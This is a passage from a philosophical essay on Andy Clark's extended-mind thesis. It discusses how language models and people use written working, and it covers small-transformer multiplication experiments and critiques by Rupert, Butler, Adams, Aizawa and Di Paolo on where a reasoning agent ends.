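Lampinen thinks these results bear out what Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote in 1986. These models usually write out their steps. Each word the network produces becomes part of its input for the next one, so the text can do for the network roughly what the page does for the schoolchild. The ability to see a promising path is still in the network. Lampinen points to Google DeepMind's entries in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The 2024 system searched for proofs in a strict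 formal language, after people had translated the problems, and reached the silver-medal standard. The 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language throughout and reached the gold-medal standard.

Rothschild argues that words help so much because they leave so much out. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits as plain text, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. Anyone who predicts what happens next from the video must first work out which details matter, which the writer of the sentence has already done. Fodor worried that no machine could identify which of its beliefs were relevant to a question. Rothschild says that language models seem to have either solved this problem or made it irrelevant, and one reason may be that people had already picked out some of the relevant details when they chose their words.

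The models thus start from a vast stock of human cognitive technology, which fits Clark's account of each generation inheriting the tools of the last. They are weaker evidence about brains because, as Rothschild warns, language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while babies and animals understand a good deal about objects and causes without words. He finds more direct support in research on number, which suggests that people need a system of counting symbols to grasp exactly four or five things, but not to grasp one, two or three, or the idea of "more".

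Small networks allow a closer look at what written steps do. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained language models with only two layers to multiply one four-digit number by another. The difficulty is in the running total for each column. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at zero, the total for column k is

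tₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1.

Dividing a column's total, tₖ, by 10 gives a remainder, which is the digit to write, and a whole-number quotient, which is the new carry. For 67 × 9, the totals are 63, 60 and 6, so the digits from right to left are 3, 0 and 6. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the total for a middle column can include up to four products plus the carry.

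Bai and colleagues compared three ways of training.

| What the network saw in training | Whole answers correct |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and answers only | under 1% |
| Written working as well, a little less of it at each stage until none was left | 100% |
| No written working, but an extra task of estimating each column's running total | 99% |

The first network got about 81 per cent of the digits right but never learned the middle ones, and a network with twelve layers did no better. These were tiny models trained on a single task, so we can't infer anything from their failures about what current AI systems can do.

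The second network is a clear case of internalisation. By the end it wrote down only the answer. Bai and colleagues found that its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products in its inner states, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each column. This scheme differed from the written working, which had multiplied the whole first number by each digit of the second in turn. The third network shows that written working is not the only way to learn the skill. But the running totals it had to estimate are much like what a pupil would jot down, and the researchers chose them because they already knew how to multiply.

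Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, got a network to multiply in a way much closer to dovetailing. Wei set out the products of the binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, so that the network could finish the calculation by repeating one step that involved only neighbouring squares. A network with just 321 adjustable numbers learned this step from numbers of two to six binary digits. By repeating it, the network got the right answer in every test, on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. The grid stored the digits and kept them aligned, as squared paper does. Five other networks learned the single step perfectly from the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids, so evidently the network also had to suit the layout. Wei had designed the grid and filled in the products beforehand, so the network was given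 its notation, much as a child is.

Networks can therefore learn to do a task internally or continue to rely on an external aid, depending largely on how they are trained. Bai and colleagues gradually removed the written working, and the network learned to do the task without it. Wei never removed the grid, and the network learned only its own small part of the task. We can't tell from these experiments which outcome is more common in people, and there is no reason to expect the same one for every skill. Schools, for example, want children to know their times tables by heart but let them use paper for long multiplication.

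## Where does the reasoning agent end?

Clark holds both that human reason depends on tools and that tools are sometimes part of the reasoning agent. The evidence about sketching and sums supports the first claim, while the second needs a separate argument. A schoolchild who can do long multiplication only on paper, for example, needs the paper, but that doesn't show the paper is part of the child.

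In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) cites Clark's 2001 paper as an example of the stronger claim, which he calls extended cognition, because it describes an intelligent process as one that "zig-zags between brain, body, and world". Rupert prefers what he calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking happens inside the body but relies heavily on things outside it. For example, a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room, can look for something that moves instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her. He saves some work by relying on the room, but nobody would call the room part of his mind.

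Even if we can't understand thinking without studying its surroundings, it doesn't follow that those surroundings are part of thinking. Rupert points out that to understand why Germany invaded Poland, we have to know about the German economy in the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. If the extended and embedded views explain the facts equally well, he thinks we should choose the embedded one, because it changes less of what we already believe.

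### The encyclopedia in the garage

If tools can be parts of a mind, it is hard to say where the mind ends. Philosophers call this the problem of mental bloat. Clark raised it himself in *Being There*, where he says that nobody knows everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* just because they pay the instalments and have room for it in their garage (quoted in Smart 2017, *Extended Cognition and the Internet*).

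Clark's solution is to hold any tool to the conditions he and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook: reliable availability, regular use, easy access and near-automatic trust. In *Memento's Revenge*, a reply to critics, he says that a book in a home library doesn't meet these conditions, and that other people usually don't either. He also rules out Google on a mobile device, because we don't automatically believe what we find there. Smart notices a further difficulty with phones. Otto has his entries wherever he has his notebook, but someone with a phone and no signal can't get the information.

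Rupert thinks the conditions still count too much information as belief. Suppose Otto can ring directory enquiries at any time, does so whenever he needs a number, and believes whatever the operator tells him. The conditions would then imply that he already believes the correct phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. Clark and Chalmers could exclude these numbers by requiring that Otto has consciously accepted the information at some point, a condition they were unsure about. But conscious acceptance presumably happens in the head. If that is what makes a notebook entry a belief, Rupert says, it is more natural to think that Otto uses the notebook than that it is part of him.

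Stricter conditions also leave fewer real examples. In their chapter *How to Situate Cognition*, Clark and the philosopher Robert Wilson admit that probably no notebook anyone now carries would meet them. This matters because few people deny that a mind *could* extend beyond the head. According to *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, a reply by the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the radical claim is that human thinking extends into tools in many ordinary cases. Clark's best ordinary cases are sketching and doing sums, but a scrap of paper used once and thrown away is not reliably available. The conditions were made for stored beliefs and don't fit these cases.

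### The hippocampus

Clark also argues more generally against critics who exclude tools because tools lack some special feature of the inner agent. Keith Butler, for example, wrote in 1998 that "the locus of computational and cognitive control resides inside the head". On this view, a notebook may influence what Otto does, but his brain ultimately controls it. Clark asks what happens if we apply this test to the brain itself, particularly the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events.

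1. Suppose that something is part of the agent only if it has the final say over what the agent does.
2. The hippocampus doesn't have the final say. It helps to store and retrieve memories, which other parts of the brain then use.
3. So the hippocampus is not part of the agent.
4. But the hippocampus plainly is part of the agent, so the test is wrong.

One could reject the last step and accept that the reasoning agent is very small. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, came close to this. Rupert explains that Simon treated long-term memory much like external records, as part of the environment in which the mind's basic processes, such as search, operate. This view is consistent, but it implies that everything a person has learned is outside her mind.

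In *Memento's Revenge* Clark applies the test of ultimate control to the brain itself. If only the frontal lobes make final decisions, the test limits the mind to the frontal lobes. If no part of the brain makes them, as Dennett sometimes suggests, there is no agent at all. This seems to me a good argument against a core agent, an inner centre of decision that the rest of the brain merely serves. It also defeats the test as it stands.

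Butler also objected that Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga doesn't have to look at anything. Appealing to the hippocampus doesn't defeat this test, because the hippocampus passes it. Clark answers that if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading an entry is more like remembering than like seeing something outside, but then each side is assuming the boundary it wants to prove.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a separate reason for drawing the boundary at the body. Other people and animals can tamper with things in public places, so we have to be wary of what our senses tell us, whereas signals inside the body pass between parts that evolved to cooperate. Clark replies that people are often not on their guard. In experiments on "change blindness", viewers miss large changes to a filmed scene while they attend to something else. Clark suggests that they rely on the scene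 as a dependable outside memory. He grants that information in a public place probably never works quite like information in the brain, but doubts that an exact match is necessary.

### Close connection and lasting connection

Lasting integration is a better test for Clark's opponents to use. A hippocampus exchanges signals with the rest of the brain throughout a person's life, and each changes the other. Wilson and Clark accept that integration matters. They say a hippocampus in someone's head would not be part of her mind if it had no working connection to the rest of her brain, but one in a distant vat would be if it exchanged signals with her brain in the normal way.

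Wilson and Clark also give this answer to Adams and Aizawa, who accuse defenders of extended cognition of confusing causes with parts. Coffee, for example, affects how people think but isn't part of their thinking. Wilson and Clark agree that a causal connection isn't enough, but say that the right kind is. So to tell whether a tool is part of someone's thinking, we need to know how closely, and for how long, the person and the tool are connected.

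Rupert's evidence about memory is useful here, though he uses it for a different purpose. In one kind of experiment, people learn the names of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, so John is now with Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than they would learn a list of new names, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence to connect them, but making up a sentence makes no difference if they can look the answer up. Rupert concludes that memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that one theory is unlikely to explain both.

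Clark replies, fairly, that the parts of a system needn't be alike. A heart and a lung are very different parts of one body, and if Martians had memories in which old pairs never interfered with new ones, we would still call them memories. But the same evidence suggests that notebooks are poorly integrated. Old pairs interfere with new ones because the things a person remembers affect each other, whereas an entry on page 12 of Otto's notebook stays the same whatever he writes on page 40. Clark accepts that notebook entries take no part in the "underground reorganizations" of human memory, and says that what matters is how they guide Otto once he has read them. They do guide him much as memories would, but a street sign would also guide him that way once he had read it.

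A sum on paper is the reverse of this. The person and the page are closely connected for a minute or so, and then she throws the paper away. Wilson and Clark call such arrangements "transient extended cognitive systems". They point out that a computation can run across several networked computers, and see no reason why one that involves a person has to stop at the skull. This makes it reasonable to call the page part of the calculation, but gives us no reason to call it part of the person, who was there before the sum and will be there afterwards.

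Rupert insists on this difference. Developmental psychologists want to know how Sally changes between the ages of two and six, not how to describe a series of short-lived objects such as Sally plus the ball she bounced one afternoon. She may learn to walk on one floor and then walk on many others, so the skill is evidently hers. Wilson and Clark reply that psychologists can still keep track of Sally, because each temporary system has a "more-or-less persisting biological bundle" at its center. They thereby concede most of what Rupert needs, since Sally is then the one who reasons, even if a piece of paper is briefly part of her reasoning.

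Rupert would not go even that far, and would treat the page as something that thinking uses. Wilson and Clark respond by parodying this view with the claim that only one neuron really thinks and the rest of the brain supports it. We reject that claim because theories about larger parts of the brain explain more. Wilson and Clark expect theories about people together with their tools to succeed in the same way, but they call this an "empirical bet", and it has not been clearly settled. Clark's explanation of human reason doesn't depend on the result, because written numerals make long multiplication possible whether we call them parts of the process or aids to it.

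Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Life*, complains that the debate relies too much on intuitions about what counts as thinking. He defines an agent by its autonomy. Living things are autonomous because they keep themselves going in conditions that would otherwise destroy them. This definition explains the difference between the hippocampus and the notebook without mentioning control. The hippocampus is one of the parts of a living thing that keep each other alive, while a notebook can last fifty years in a drawer without any such upkeep.

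Di Paolo says that thinking is a relation between an agent and its surroundings, so it has no location, in the head or elsewhere, much as a car's speed is not inside its engine. On his account, a live cricket is an agent and Webb's robot is not, because the robot does nothing to keep itself in existence. The account does not distinguish agents that can reason from those that can't.

### Putting the organism back at the centre

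Clark's view later moved in this direction. In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), he said that human thinking is centred on the organism, though not bounded by it. The brain usually brings itself, the body and tools together for a task, and the thinking then takes place across all three.

That left a puzzle about how the brain finds the right tool at the right time if no inner planner chooses it. In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, Clark turns to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. It chooses between actions by predicting the results of each. For example, someone with twelve things to buy may expect to forget some if she relies on memory, and so write a list. Using a tool is an action like any other, so a brain that works this way will use tools whenever it expects them to help. *Recruitment Revisited* (2024) calls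 the proposal promising but incomplete, because it overlooks a difference between two kinds of recruitment.

Clark's later position puts the brain at the centre of thinking without restoring the core agent. On this theory, prediction goes on throughout the brain, and no single small part makes the decisions for the rest. But Butler was right that people and their tools are not equal partners, because brains recruit notebooks and not the other way round. A phone that buzzes with a reminder comes a little closer to recruiting a brain. Butler could now say that something belongs to the agent if it is part of the lasting system that does the recruiting. The hippocampus is part of that system and the notebook isn't, so Clark's argument from the hippocampus doesn't refute this version.

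### Good reasons and blame

Knowing where the agent ends would not tell us when it has good reason for what it believes, and Clark doesn't explain this in the 2001 paper. The navigator who works out a ship's speed by dropping two digits may have no idea why the rule works. His belief could be justified because the method is reliable, or justification could require reasons that someone can give, which only the method's designer has. If Clark is right about how people reason, much of human knowledge depends on methods that the people using them may not be able to explain.

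The condition of automatic trust makes the problem worse. Clark says the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if Otto began to suspect tampering and check his entries. Otto could thus lose part of his mind by taking a sensible precaution. Clark's defence is that we trust our own memories without checking them, and that a notebook may be "as secure as it needs to be". That may well be true, but Otto's trust would feel the same to him if someone had been altering the pages. So even if automatic trust helps determine what belongs to a mind, it can't make a belief reasonable.

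Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a nurse gives the wrong dose because a colleague copied the wrong number onto a chart. The mistake looks like a lapse of the nurse's memory if the chart is part of the nurse's mind, but if the chart is a tool, the colleague misled the nurse. A hospital would sensibly ask who wrote the number and who should have checked it, and the answers are the same on either view. Rupert notes that Clark sometimes resists extending the *self* into the world, partly out of concern for moral responsibility.

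Generative AI makes both problems harder, because it can supply an argument as well as store one. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark treats it as a continuation of people's long history of thinking with tools, and wants people to become better at judging when to trust it. That is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier conditions, which require a person to trust a tool automatically if it is to count as part of her mind. A student who copies out a chatbot's argument meets that requirement and one who checks every step does not, although the student who checks has a better claim to be the author of the conclusion.

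The 2001 paper ends by describing rationality as "broadly appropriate adaptive response" in context. This fits Clark's view that reasoning can be a skill and involve many kinds of resources. But a female cricket that turns towards a male's song is also responding appropriately and adaptively. The definition would make her rational, although Clark had insisted on a deep discontinuity between human thought and that of other animals. The definition may also exclude some of the best human reasoning. A mathematician who spends ten years proving a theorem of no practical use is responding well to reasons, but it is hard to see how that response is adaptive.

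Clark could have drawn the line at the ability to criticise one's own thoughts, which *Magic Words* discusses. A cricket that walks up to a loudspeaker playing the male's song has made a mistake, but she can't ask what led her there or whether it was a good reason to come. Someone who gets a sum wrong can go back over the page and find the line with the error.
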